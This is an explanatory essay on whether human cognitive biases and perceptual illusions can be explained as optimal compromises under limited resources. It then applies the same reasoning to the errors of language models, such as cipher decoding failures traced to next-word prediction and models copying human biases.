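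Showing that people respond to costs is also easier than showing that they respond optimally. Anyone who tries harder when accuracy is rewarded will produce roughly the pattern in the table. When people lost points for time but not for errors, they would have earned the most by clicking at once without adjusting, yet they still moved a fifth to a quarter of the way. They may have cared about being right, or they may have ignored the incentives, since a perfect prediction in the first experiment earned only one cent. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that, with only two levels of each cost, they could not tell whether people adjust their effort gradually or switch between a fast and a slow way of thinking.

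Even if people stop adjusting at the right time, they may have started from a bad anchor. In conversation, a number in someone's question is often a useful hint, so people can sensibly start from it. A number from a wheel of fortune contains no information about the United Nations, and the effort of thinking does not explain why anyone should start there. At most, people may be applying a habit from conversation in a laboratory where it doesn't help.

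### Limited memory: why random sequences look wrong

When people try to write down a random series of coin tosses, they switch between heads and tails too often and produce too few long runs. Psychologists often connect this with the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails becomes more likely after a run of heads. *A Re-Examination of "Bias" in Human Randomness Perception* (Warren, Gostoli and colleagues, 2017) argues that people's sequences look much less biased once we consider that people see only short stretches of tosses and remember only the last few.

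Their argument relies on the fact that someone who watches three fair coin tosses is more likely to see heads then tails (HT) at least once than two heads in a row (HH), even though the two pairs are equally common on average. Across the eight possible sequences, each pair occurs four times in total. But HHH contains HH twice, so HH appears in only three of the sequences, while HT appears in four.

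The effect is larger in longer sequences. In 20 fair tosses, any particular pattern of four occurs 1.0625 times on average. Yet just over half of such sequences contain no run of four heads, while only about a quarter lack three heads followed by a tail. A person who watches 20 tosses and remembers four at a time will therefore often see no run of four heads.

Warren and colleagues showed 12 students 600 random ones and zeros in blocks of 20 and asked them to produce 600 more like them. The students were biased by the usual measure, since a given run of four identical digits, such as 0000, occurred about 0.7 times per block, while a fair source would average 1.0625. But the researchers also counted how many blocks contained each four-digit pattern at least once. Across the 16 patterns, the students' rates correlated at 0.971 with those of a truly random source. In simulations, even slightly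 biased random sources matched a fair source noticeably less well. The students' shortage of runs came largely from a lack of blocks with very many runs, which a fair source produces only occasionally.

A high correlation means that the two sets of rates rise and fall together, not that they are equal. The students had also just watched 600 random digits, which may have helped them. A second experiment also included sequences that people produced before they had seen any. It again showed bias in the average counts and a close match on measures suited to short sequences.

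Both ways of counting are correct, but they suit different purposes. Counting whether a pattern appears at all is useful for knowing what 20 tosses usually look like. It doesn't help a gambler who has just seen three heads and wants to bet on the next toss. Limited experience may explain why the gambler expects tails, but the chance of another head is still 50%.

### Unequal costs: why people might expect the worse mistake

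*Error Management Theory* (Haselton and Buss, 2000) applies the reasoning behind the flood siren to evolution. If one kind of mistake repeatedly left human ancestors with fewer offspring than the opposite kind did, natural selection would favour people who tended to make the opposite kind.

Their main examples come from dating. They argue that missing a woman's sexual interest would have done an ancestral man more harm than wrongly assuming it, so men should tend to overestimate it. For a woman, trusting a man who then abandoned her would have done more harm than doubting a man who meant to stay, so women should tend to underestimate men's commitment.

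In two questionnaire studies, with 217 and 289 participants, Haselton and Buss asked men and women what various behaviours revealed about a person's intentions. Women inferred less commitment from men's behaviour than men did. Men tended to infer more sexual interest from women's behaviour than women did, but this difference disappeared when the men were judging their own sisters. The exception fits the theory, because men don't risk missing a sexual opportunity when they underestimate a sister's interest.

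These studies compare one group's opinions with another's, so they have no independent ground truth. If women expect less commitment from men than other men do, women may be too sceptical, or men may be too generous about other men. To find out which, a researcher would have to record what the people being judged intended or later did.

The theory itself also has a problem. Unequal costs can justify a biased action without justifying a biased belief, as McKay and Efferson (2010) point out in *The Subtleties of Error Management*. The town with the flood siren can correctly believe that the chance of a flood is 20% and still sound the siren, because its threshold of 10% already accounts for the costs.

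Exaggerating the probability as well would count the harms twice. Suppose the town treats a true probability of 5% as if it were 20%. It then sounds the siren, which does 0.95 units of harm on average (a 95% chance of a false alarm that does 1 unit). Staying silent would do only 0.45 units on average (a 5% chance of a missed flood that does 9 units). Similarly, a man could know that a woman is probably not interested and still decide that it is worth asking.

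McKay and Efferson also say that a biased belief could help when something prevents people from holding accurate beliefs or acting on them properly, because one error can compensate for another. Suppose an old siren always sounds when its reading exceeds 50%, and nobody can change that setting. If the siren should sound when the true probability is 10%, an engineer could make the sensor read 50% at that point. A biased belief could likewise help people if their thresholds for action are hard to change.

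So the theory needs evidence of such a constraint, as well as evidence that one kind of error does more harm than the other. A biased belief also has a disadvantage that a biased threshold avoids, because people use the same belief for several decisions. If the town's farmers use the altered flood sensor to decide whether to plant, they may leave good fields empty. With an accurate sensor, each user could set a threshold based on how much each kind of error would harm them.

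### Are illusions errors at all?

Weiss and colleagues call the slow speed people perceive an optimal estimate, but they accept that it is wrong. In their model, the visual system tries to recover the true speed and does so as well as the noise allows. The correct answer is therefore part of the objective, and the way of estimating speed that causes the illusion also reduces the average error over many cases.

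On this view, a person who sees fewer illusions does not necessarily have better vision. *What visual illusions teach us about schizophrenia* (Notredame, Pins and colleagues, 2014) reviews relevant experiments, including one in which people compared the contrast of two patches, one of which sometimes had a high-contrast ring around it. The ring distorts most people's judgement, but it had less effect on 15 people with schizophrenia, who were therefore more accurate than both healthy people and people with other psychiatric conditions. One explanation is that their visual systems make less use of context, which usually helps but is misleading in this task.

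The evidence is mixed, however. Some studies in the review found that people with schizophrenia were just as susceptible to illusions as others, or more so. In a larger study of the contrast illusion, with 132 patients, the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for attention.

Felin, Koenderink and Krueger (2016), in *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye*, reject the standard that most of this research relies on. To call a perception an illusion, a scientist has to claim to know how things really are, an assumed viewpoint that they call the "all-seeing eye". They argue that Simon and Kahneman rejected the all-knowing decision-maker of economics but made the same assumption about the scientist, who can supposedly see every option and say which is best.

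Felin and colleagues also object to treating perception as a camera that makes more or less accurate copies of the world. They argue that what an animal perceives depends on what kind of animal it is and what it is doing, and that evolution rewards useful perceptions, which need not be true. They compare perception to a user interface, where a folder icon helps people find their files even though nothing inside the computer looks like a folder. In their view, a perception succeeds if it serves the perceiver. They accept that comparing perception with a measured stimulus can be useful when a scientist wants people to detect something specific, but they think that calling a mismatch a bias does not explain it.

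This criticism applies to optimal-compromise explanations as well as to lists of human errors. Vision scientists compare people with a perfect estimator called an "ideal observer", but a scientist has to decide what it should estimate. Someone who thinks vision exists to guide action has no particular reason to choose speed in degrees per second for it to estimate.

*Mind, rationality, and cognition* includes seven commentaries on this argument, ranging from severe criticism to support. In theirs, Chater and Oaksford defend using an external standard to explain what a system does. Biologists explain the heart by its function of pumping blood and judge how well it works by a standard from outside the heart. A psychologist who treats vision as a way of estimating motion does the same. By this standard, a perception succeeds if it performs its function well. Chater and Oaksford agree with their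 opponents that many aspects of perception and thought have no objective goal or true description to compare them with.

They add that much research on decisions doesn't need an all-knowing observer, because it defines success as coherence and tests only whether a person's preferences fit together. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea, tea to milk, and milk to coffee. If they have coffee, a trader can offer them milk for a small fee, then tea for another fee, then coffee for a third. They end up with the drink they started with and less money, and the trader can begin again. An outsider can see that these preferences are inconsistent without deciding which drink is best.

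Coherence is a weak test, though. People who were certain their town would never flood could have perfectly consistent preferences and still be wrong. To assess errors like misjudging the speed of a faint pattern, a scientist needs an external standard, such as the true speed or how well the perceiver acts on what they see.

Researchers could compare these two standards by measuring both the speeds that people see in everyday life and the prior that best explains their illusions. The prior should roughly match those speeds if the visual system aims at accuracy, but it could differ if the system aims at useful action, for example because underestimating the speed of an approaching object is more dangerous than overestimating it. Weiss and colleagues suggested measuring the motion in natural scenes to check their prior, but researchers would also need to know which mistakes harm the perceiver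 most.

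## Can any error be made to look optimal?

To explain an error as an optimal compromise, a researcher has to make assumptions about the person's goal and prior, and about the penalties and limits they face. If the researcher can choose all of these after seeing the behaviour, almost any error will be optimal under some set of assumptions. Critics have raised this objection mainly against Bayesian models of the mind, which combine a prior with new evidence by the rules of probability. Weiss and colleagues' explanation of motion illusions is one such model.

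### Just-so stories

Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, compare many of these Bayesian models to just-so stories, Rudyard Kipling's children's tales about how animals got their odd features. They argue that if the data had been different, researchers would have built a different model and still concluded that people are close to optimal.

Bowers and Davis give the example of how fast faint patterns seem to move. If people expect slow motion, faint patterns should look slower than bold ones at any speed. Thompson, Brooks and Hammett (2006) found this at low speeds, but at higher speeds people often overestimated how fast faint patterns were moving. Stocker and Simoncelli noted that if their own data showed this overestimation, their Bayesian model could fit it with a prior that rises again at high speeds. Bowers and Davis object that the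 only reason to adopt such a prior is to fit the data.

Researchers can adjust the goal in the same way. Football goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, but they usually jump too early. Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie (2009) suggested that goalkeepers also want to avoid feeling bad after a goal, and that a goalkeeper who has jumped has at least visibly tried. Bowers and Davis find this reasonable. However, if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have said that they were optimally preventing goals. The explanation would be more convincing if it correctly predicted something else, for example that goalkeepers jump early less often in training, when no crowd is watching.

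A third example is a reasoning task in which people see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7. They choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 2 on the other. Only the A and the 7 could break the rule, but people often choose the 2 and rarely the 7. Oaksford and Chater (1994) argued that this is a good strategy if the things a rule mentions are rare. Someone who wants to know whether nettles sting will learn more from the few plants that sting than from the thousands that don't.

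But in a related task, where people judge whether a conclusion follows from such a rule, the model fitted the results of 65 experiments only if the A and the 2 were fairly common. Oaksford and Chater replied that people treat the rule as a conjecture in the first task and as an assertion in the second. They may be right, but they added this assumption in response to the data, as Bowers and Davis point out.

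Matt Jones and Bradley Love made a similar criticism in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011). They objected to theories that start from the task and the environment and say little about how the mind works, and they noted that researchers rarely compare Bayesian models with different assumptions. Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied in *The imaginary fundamentalists* that nobody holds the extreme view Jones and Love attacked, and that Bayesian researchers do compare models rigorously. *Post hoc rationalism in science* (2011) argues that Jones and Love's criticism was too narrow, because people who use no Bayesian models also call judgements rational after seeing the data. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* adds that researchers choose the tasks as well as the models, which gives them another way to find a match.

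Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) argue in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that other theories have the same problem. For example, some network models of reading include the logarithm of how often each word occurs only because it fits how quickly people recognise words. Griffiths and colleagues think Bayesian models attract more criticism because their assumptions are easier to see. Bowers and Davis accept that other models can be just as flexible, but say they singled out Bayesian models because supporters often claim these are more constrained than the alternatives.

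### Trading expectations for costs

Suppose three towns have flood sirens and identical river gauges. The cautious town thinks a flood is as likely as a dry night, so its prior odds of a flood are 1, but treats a missed flood as nine times as bad as a false alarm. The gloomy town treats the two mistakes as equally bad but thinks floods are nine times as likely as dry nights. The third town thinks floods are moderately more likely than dry nights and treats a missed flood as moderately worse than a false alarm.

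A gauge reading's likelihood ratio is how many times as common the reading is before a flood as before a dry night. A town does best to sound its siren when the prior odds, the likelihood ratio and the cost ratio multiply to more than 1. In all three towns, the prior odds times the cost ratio is 9. A reading that is five times as common before a dry night as before a flood has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, so the product is 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 and all three towns sound their sirens. If the likelihood ratio is 0.1, the product is 0.9 and they all stay silent.

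| Town | Prior odds of a flood | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Product | Chance of a flood when the likelihood ratio is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 9 | 9 | 17% |
| In between | 3 | 3 | 9 | 38% |
| Gloomy | 9 | 1 | 9 | 64% |

The three towns will do the same thing every evening, so a researcher can't tell from their siren records which is which. One who assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad will conclude that all three towns are gloomy, while one who assumes even odds will conclude that all three are cautious.

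Asking each town how likely a flood is would tell them apart, and flood records would show whose expectations were accurate. Changing the costs can also tell them apart, but only if the new costs replace the old ones. Doubling the harm from a false alarm halves all three products, so the towns would still behave alike. If a government instead took over all the costs and fined towns equally for both mistakes, the cautious town would sound its siren only at a likelihood ratio above 1, while the gloomy town would still sound its siren at any ratio above one ninth.

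This works only if the towns care about nothing except the fines. People may ignore the costs an experimenter sets, as some participants in the bus experiment by Lieder and colleagues may have done.

In *Sensory and decisional components of endogenous attention are dissociable*, observers had to report where an event had occurred, and a cue drew their attention to one location. The researchers calculated a cost ratio for each location by dividing the prior odds by the criterion that observers seemed to use. If all errors had cost the same, the ratio would have been 1. It was mostly above 1 at the cued location and below 1 elsewhere, which they took as a sign that observers treated some errors as worse than others. But observers who treated all errors alike and misjudged how often events happened at each location could have produced the same result.

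### Goals and failures of reasoning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were interested in AI systems that would learn what people want by watching what they do. Such a system has to work out both a person's goals and how well the person pursues them.

Suppose Maria sets her alarm for six every evening and turns it off every morning without getting up. Each row of the table explains everything she does.

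| What Maria wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To get up early | Sensibly, except that she gives in when she is sleepy |
| Nothing | She does these things whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she does | She always picks the action she likes best |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | She always picks the action she likes least |
| To avoid getting up early | She mistakes each goal for its opposite, then plans as in the first row |

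Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "planner", written *p*, for a way of choosing actions. A planner takes a reward function, *R*, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and produces a policy, π, which is what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward function explain the policy if *p*(*R*) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner fits, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. Observing the person for longer doesn't help identify the reward function, since they already assume in the proof that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

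Most people would dismiss all but the first row as far-fetched. Scientists often rule out far-fetched explanations with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation that fits can be turned into a description of the policy by adding one short instruction, to apply the planner to the goal, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The explanations in the second, third and fourth rows consist of only that description and a short instruction such as "do this whatever the goal", so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

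The last row is more complicated than the first by only two minus signs, one in front of the goal and one in front of the planner, so simplicity can't distinguish what Maria wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the silly ones. A full account of someone's biases would have to include how strong each one is in each situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

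A program's length also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. The result therefore assumes a language that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number.

To choose between the rows, an observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The idea that biases make the best use of limited mental resources might provide others. But Armstrong and Mindermann say this idea looks extremely difficult to apply, and they reject its premise that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

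The rows all predict the same thing, so someone who only wants to predict when Maria will get up doesn't need to choose between them. Someone who wants to help her does need to choose, as does a psychologist who wants to call her behaviour an error. The developers of an AI model at least know what the training objective was, although the model may have learned to pursue something else.

### Biases that run away from the prior

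Shrinkage pulls estimates towards what is common. Vertical lines are common in everyday scenes, so a slightly tilted line should look closer to vertical than it is. But people often see it as more tilted than it is, which looks like evidence against the whole approach.

The neuroscientists Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker explained such biases by efficient coding, the idea that the brain uses its limited capacity to represent common values more precisely than rare ones. Suppose the visual system has an internal scale with steps at tilts of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 degrees from vertical. The steps are closest together near vertical, where most lines are, so the system uses each step equally often. Noise makes every reading either one step too high or one step too low, with equal probability.

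A line tilted by 4 degrees then gives a reading of 2 or 8. A reading of 2 could come from a line tilted by 1 or 4 degrees, so the estimate with the lowest squared error is their average, 2.5. A reading of 8 could come from 4 or 16, so the best estimate is 10. The average estimate for the 4-degree line is therefore 6.25 degrees. The estimates are biased away from vertical because the steps are larger on that side.

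On its own, this explanation seems to strengthen the objection. A Bayesian model can fit a bias towards the prior and, with efficient coding, a bias away from it too. Even with efficient coding, the direction of the bias depends on the loss. With a fine scale and a little noise, a system that always chose the most probable tilt would see lines as closer to vertical than they are.

Wei and Stocker then derived a prediction that is much harder to adjust. The smallest difference in tilt that people can reliably detect, the discrimination threshold, should be proportional to the size of the steps. The bias comes from the difference between neighbouring steps. That difference is roughly the size of a step multiplied by how quickly step size changes with tilt, which is half the slope of the squared step size. So the bias at each tilt should be proportional to the slope of the squared threshold:

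bias = constant × slope of (threshold²)

Suppose people can just distinguish lines 1 degree apart at a tilt of 5 degrees, 2 degrees apart at 15 and 3 degrees apart at 25. The squares of these thresholds are 1, 4 and 9, which rise by 3 and then by 5. The average bias between 15 and 25 degrees should therefore be five thirds of the average bias between 5 and 15. The bias should be zero where the threshold is constant and reverse direction where the threshold falls.

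The prior does not appear in the formula, so nobody can adjust it to make the theory fit the data. The constant depends on the noise and the loss, but the same constant has to fit every tilt. Researchers can also measure biases and thresholds in separate experiments. In *Lawful relation between perceptual bias and discriminability* (2017), Wei and Stocker reported that a wide range of published data supported the prediction. These results are much better evidence for the theory than the explanation of the tilted lines alone, which started from a bias that was already known.

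Researchers who test the formula have to make sure they are measuring the right bias. In an experiment in *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference*, people judged whether a group of lines was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise from a boundary, and then reproduced the lines' orientation. Their reproductions were tilted further from the boundary than the lines were, especially when the display was noisy or the orientation was close to the boundary. The study connects this bias with the judgement people had just made. If the boundary were vertical, a researcher could easily mistake the bias for the effect of efficient coding.

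### Is optimality the right question?

In *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (2018), Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed many experiments in which people's perceptual decisions were suboptimal. They advised researchers to stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and instead build detailed models that explain it across many tasks.

*The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives* (Yeon and Rahnev, 2020) later found another shortfall. In four experiments with more than two possible answers, people lost most of the information in their sensory representations before they made a decision.

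Showing that people are suboptimal doesn't explain much either. Suppose two people add up a restaurant bill incorrectly. One forgot the service charge, and the other used the right method but misread some prices. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* points out that several earlier reports of suboptimal perception could not distinguish between these two kinds of failure, a wrong strategy and imprecise calculation.

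It can also be unclear which optimum applies. *A New Perceptual Bias Reveals Suboptimal Population Decoding of Sensory Responses* describes an experiment in which people had to distinguish between two striped patterns, one with finer stripes than the other. An ideal observer would consider only those two possibilities, but people's judgements shifted as if they were also considering many other stripe widths. The researchers concluded that people were using the evidence suboptimally. A defender of optimality could reply that everyday vision rarely offers just two possibilities, so considering many is a good habit. This might be true, but without further evidence it would be another just-so story.

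Griffiths and colleagues had already denied that Bayesian researchers are trying to prove people optimal. In their view, the optimal solution is a tool for explaining behaviour, and when people's behaviour matches it, the match suggests why they act as they do. They wrote that even the most fervent Bayesian doesn't believe people are optimal. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, found this hard to reconcile with the literature, including the title of Weiss and colleagues' paper, *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*.

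Researchers can usefully compare people's decisions with an optimum without claiming that anyone reaches it. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* measured how far people's decisions were from those of an optimal observer. Autistic and non-autistic participants fell short by similar amounts, and both groups did worse when the contrast was low.

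### What makes an explanation testable

The two sides largely agree about how to judge a Bayesian model. Griffiths and colleagues say that no single experiment can refute the general framework, though a model of a particular task can fail. Bowers and Davis accept that the framework should be judged by how productive it is, which means comparing models to see which explain more with less and make new predictions.

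A model is easier to refute if researchers measure the prior before they look at people's answers. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) did this when they asked students to predict the lifespan of a man who was already 18, 39, 61, 83 or 96. They took the prior from real lifespan data and calculated the best prediction for each age. The students' predictions were often close to these, and the researchers could not have changed the prior to improve the match.

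However, an accurate prior doesn't show that people reason as the model does. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) fitted the same results equally well with a simple rule that used only two remembered examples. Bowers and Davis suggest an even simpler explanation, that students may have known that people live to about 75 and given that answer, adding a few years if the man was already older. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) ran new experiments in which the Bayesian model did better than the two-example rule, but Bowers and Davis considered that rule a straw man.

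Researchers also have to measure the penalties for errors independently, or at least set them and check that people care about them. Otherwise they can make up for a wrong prior by choosing convenient penalties, as with the flood sirens.

Testing new predictions makes it harder to fit a model to the data after the fact. If memory shifts towards what people expect, then information passed from person to person should change until it matches their expectations. Suppose the first person in a chain sees a 130 g apple, everyone expects 100 g, and each person halves the remaining distance. The reported weights will be 115 g, 107.5 g, 103.75 g and so on, approaching 100 g. Griffiths and colleagues cite experiments on such chains as a test of this prediction, which should hold for any kind of information. But Bowers and Davis point out that any mechanism that biases memory towards existing knowledge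 could produce the same drift. A new prediction supports a Bayesian model over its rivals only if the rivals predict something different.

Some studies do make this comparison. Griffiths and colleagues mention one on visual search that tested Bayesian models against seven non-Bayesian ones. *Don't throw out the Bayes with the bathwater* (2011), another reply to Jones and Love, recommends holding Bayesian models to the same empirical standards as any others. For the faint patterns, that would mean basing the prior on measured everyday speeds and testing whether the model does better than one with no prior.

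## Do language models' mistakes follow from predicting the next word?

Developers choose a language model's training objective before training starts, so researchers can predict which mistakes the objective should cause and then look for them. This reduces the risk of inventing explanations to fit mistakes already observed. The approach has worked well for mistakes on simple puzzles. It is harder to explain why language models make some of the same errors of judgement as people, or how far next-word prediction accounts for the models' prejudices about social groups.

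### Predicting errors from the training

In *Embers of Autoregression*, the linguist Thomas McCoy and four colleagues call this method the teleological approach, from *telos*, Greek for "goal". It adapts rational analysis to AI by considering the task a system was trained on, the examples it learned from and its computing machinery. A language model is a neural network, which learns statistical patterns, and it is trained to predict the next word (also called autoregression) in text from the Internet.

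Biologists reason the same way. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds and dig them up months later, so one would expect them to remember places well. They do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried seeds. This reasoning can also explain faults. The human body plan evolved for walking on four legs, which may be one reason people get back pain from walking on two. Similarly, a model trained to predict text may have odd weaknesses when people use it for arithmetic.

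The researchers predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones that are equally simple. They also predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is probable text, and that the probability of the input would matter too, but less.

### Why probability matters when only one answer is right

In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "bat" becomes "ong" and "cat" becomes "png". Each coded message has exactly one correct solution, so how often people write about bats should not affect how "ong" is decoded.

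Bayes' rule shows why it can. The probability of an answer given the input is proportional to the product of two numbers:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

When a model decodes a message, the probability of each possible answer depends on the product of two numbers. The first is how probable the coded message would be if that answer were correct. The second is the prior, which is how common the answer is in general. For a perfect decoder, the first number is zero for every wrong answer, so the prior has no effect. But neural networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so the prior can still affect their answers.

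Suppose a model has to decode the last word of "I fed the ong". It gives "ong" a probability of 0.95 if the word is "bat" and 0.02 if the word is "cat", but people write "I fed the cat" 100 times as often as "I fed the bat". Weighting each probability by how common the sentence is gives 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for "bat" and 0.02 × 100 = 2 for "cat", so the model wrongly answers "cat". If the coded word is "png" and the model is equally imprecise, "cat" is correct and wins by 95 to 0.02. The imprecise decoding only causes mistakes when the correct answer is improbable.

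If the model learned the cipher better and the 0.02 fell to 0.002, it would get "bat" right, but it would still fail on a word 1,000 times rarer than a similar one. The researchers claim only that a system trained on this problem should behave roughly as if it multiplied these numbers, not that models actually do so.

This is another case of shrinkage towards a prior. Most messages that people write in rot-13 are ordinary sentences, so an imprecise decoder that favours ordinary sentences will be right more often than one that doesn't. Testing it on strange sentences means testing it on messages that its prior doesn't fit.

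The training objective still favours the correct answer. When a web page gives a coded message and then its solution, a model that decodes the message correctly predicts the page better and has a lower loss. The wrong answer is a good guess only for a network that hasn't learned the cipher properly. Coded messages about unusual things are so rare online that failing on them hardly raises the average loss.

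### Eleven simple tasks

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models which newer models have long since replaced. The eleven tasks were decoding shift ciphers, using a keyboard cipher, translating into Pig Latin, reversing lists of words, swapping articles with the words before them, forming acronyms, counting, sorting, multiplying, applying a linear function and giving famous people's birthdays.

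To vary the probability of the answers, they took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?") and then shuffled the result ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). The table shows some of GPT-4's results, including a counting result from *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*.

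| Task | Easier version | Accuracy | Harder version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher | Probable answer | 51% | Improbable answer | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probable answer | 97% | Improbable answer | 53% |
| Counting letters | The answer is 30 | 97% | The answer is 29 | 17% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Common variant | 42% | Rare variant | 23% |
| Encoding in rot-13 | Probable input | 21% | Improbable input | 11% |

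Many of the wrong answers were fluent sentences. When the message "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" was encoded with the rare shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It decoded the same sentence correctly when the shift was 13, which is over 100 times more common in Internet text. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it failed when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

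Language models process text in tokens that may be several letters long, so they might have failed on ciphers because they couldn't spell. The researchers checked this by asking both models to spell 1,000 words, and both scored over 99%. They also had the models choose their most probable words, so the mistakes did not come from random choice.

They claimed only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that any are impossible. They used simple prompts, though asking for step-by-step reasoning can greatly improve accuracy. They did not claim that post-training has no effect, but left it for later work and conjectured that pretraining matters more because it lasts much longer.

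### What changed when models learned to reason

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through problems in a long chain of thought before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1 from September 2024.

The probability of the answer still mattered for o1 on all four tasks tested. On the shift cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

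The effect of task frequency shrank much more. On five pairs of tasks, o1 scored about as well on the rare version as on the common one. But many of its scores were close to 100%, which could hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It was also better at a shift of 13 than at a shift of 12 when the sentences were not highly probable. On acronyms, it scored 100% using the first letters of words and 99.9% using the second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters.

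McCoy and colleagues consider these results consistent with the teleological approach, attributing o1's high scores to its training in reasoning and its remaining weaknesses to next-word prediction. This explanation is a little too convenient, because it could fit almost any amount of improvement. The direction of the effect is a better test, since next-word prediction could not easily have explained o1 doing better on improbable sentences than on probable ones.

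The approach predicts which problems are harder, so a newer model that solves all these puzzles wouldn't refute it either. To test the predictions on that model, researchers would need harder puzzles, or they could compare how much reasoning the model uses on each one.

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, ran a similar test on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and several open models. They told the models the shift and gave them 25 texts of English words and 25 of nonsense words. Most of the open models failed almost completely. With a shift of 3, GPT-4o decoded all 25 English texts but only 7 of the nonsense ones.

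They suggest a different explanation from a preference for probable answers: GPT-4o had memorised how common words look in this cipher. Their encoding results support this. With a shift of 3, GPT-4o correctly encoded 16 of the English texts and one of the nonsense texts. The correct output looks like gibberish in both cases, so a preference for ordinary English can't explain the gap. But memorisation is a less convincing explanation for the rarer shift of 9, where GPT-4o decoded 17 of the English texts and only 8 of the nonsense ones. Both explanations may be partly right, and both trace the errors to the text the model learned from.

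*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) studies a model's prior more directly by giving small models random strings of letters as if they were ciphers, with the 26 possible shifts as candidate answers. No shift fits a random string better than any other, so any consistent preference for one must come from the model.

### Do models copy human biases?

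Language models also make mistakes that resemble human errors of judgement. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight cognitive biases and collected over 2.8 million answers. Depending on the model, 17.8% to 57.3% of answers were consistent with a bias. In one of their examples, a patient must choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon succeeds 89% of the time, so someone who picks the second has reacted to the positive wording.

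But an answer that fits a bias isn't always wrong. In another illustration, one of two people is an electrician and the other is a therapist, and one wears overalls while the other wears smart clothes. Knipper and colleagues count it as a bias to guess that the smartly dressed person is the therapist. However, if electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, that guess is sensible.

One explanation for these biases is that models copy people. In the unreviewed preprint *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how far this copying goes in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. They invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a guaranteed payment in one of the currencies and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. When the guaranteed payment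 was 10, the models followed the human preference in 37.5% of sessions. When it was 5, they did so in 17%, even though this halved their expected winnings.

In a second study, the models read that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This preference doesn't show which currency people like, because anyone would take 12 units over 11 of equal value. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before.

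The other studies were about loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains. A loss aversion of 2 means that losing $1 matters as much as gaining $2. The models read about a fictitious experiment in which people were either loss averse or the opposite, and then decided whether to accept similar bets. Qwen's average loss aversion was 1.74 after reading about loss-averse people and about 0.94 after reading about the opposite. GPT-4o showed a smaller difference in the same direction, with averages of about 1.24 and 1.07. Whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43 made almost no difference.

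Finally, the models read summaries of real research that described loss aversion as a bias. With no summary, GPT-4o's loss aversion was 1.09. It was 1.79 after the model read a summary of a paper that estimated people's loss aversion at 1.96, and 1.04 after a summary of one that estimated it at 1.07. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that research on biases could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. But they had instructed the models to answer using only the information provided, so the models may have been following that instruction.

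This sort of copying is not necessarily a failure for a system that predicts text. A page about how much people like Tenits could plausibly continue with text by a writer who also likes them. The experiments show that models copy behaviour described in a prompt, but this is not direct evidence that their usual biases come from the training text.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) separates the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning examples and random variation in training on models' biases. It compares models by their overall pattern of biases and traces those biases to pretraining, though later training modifies them.

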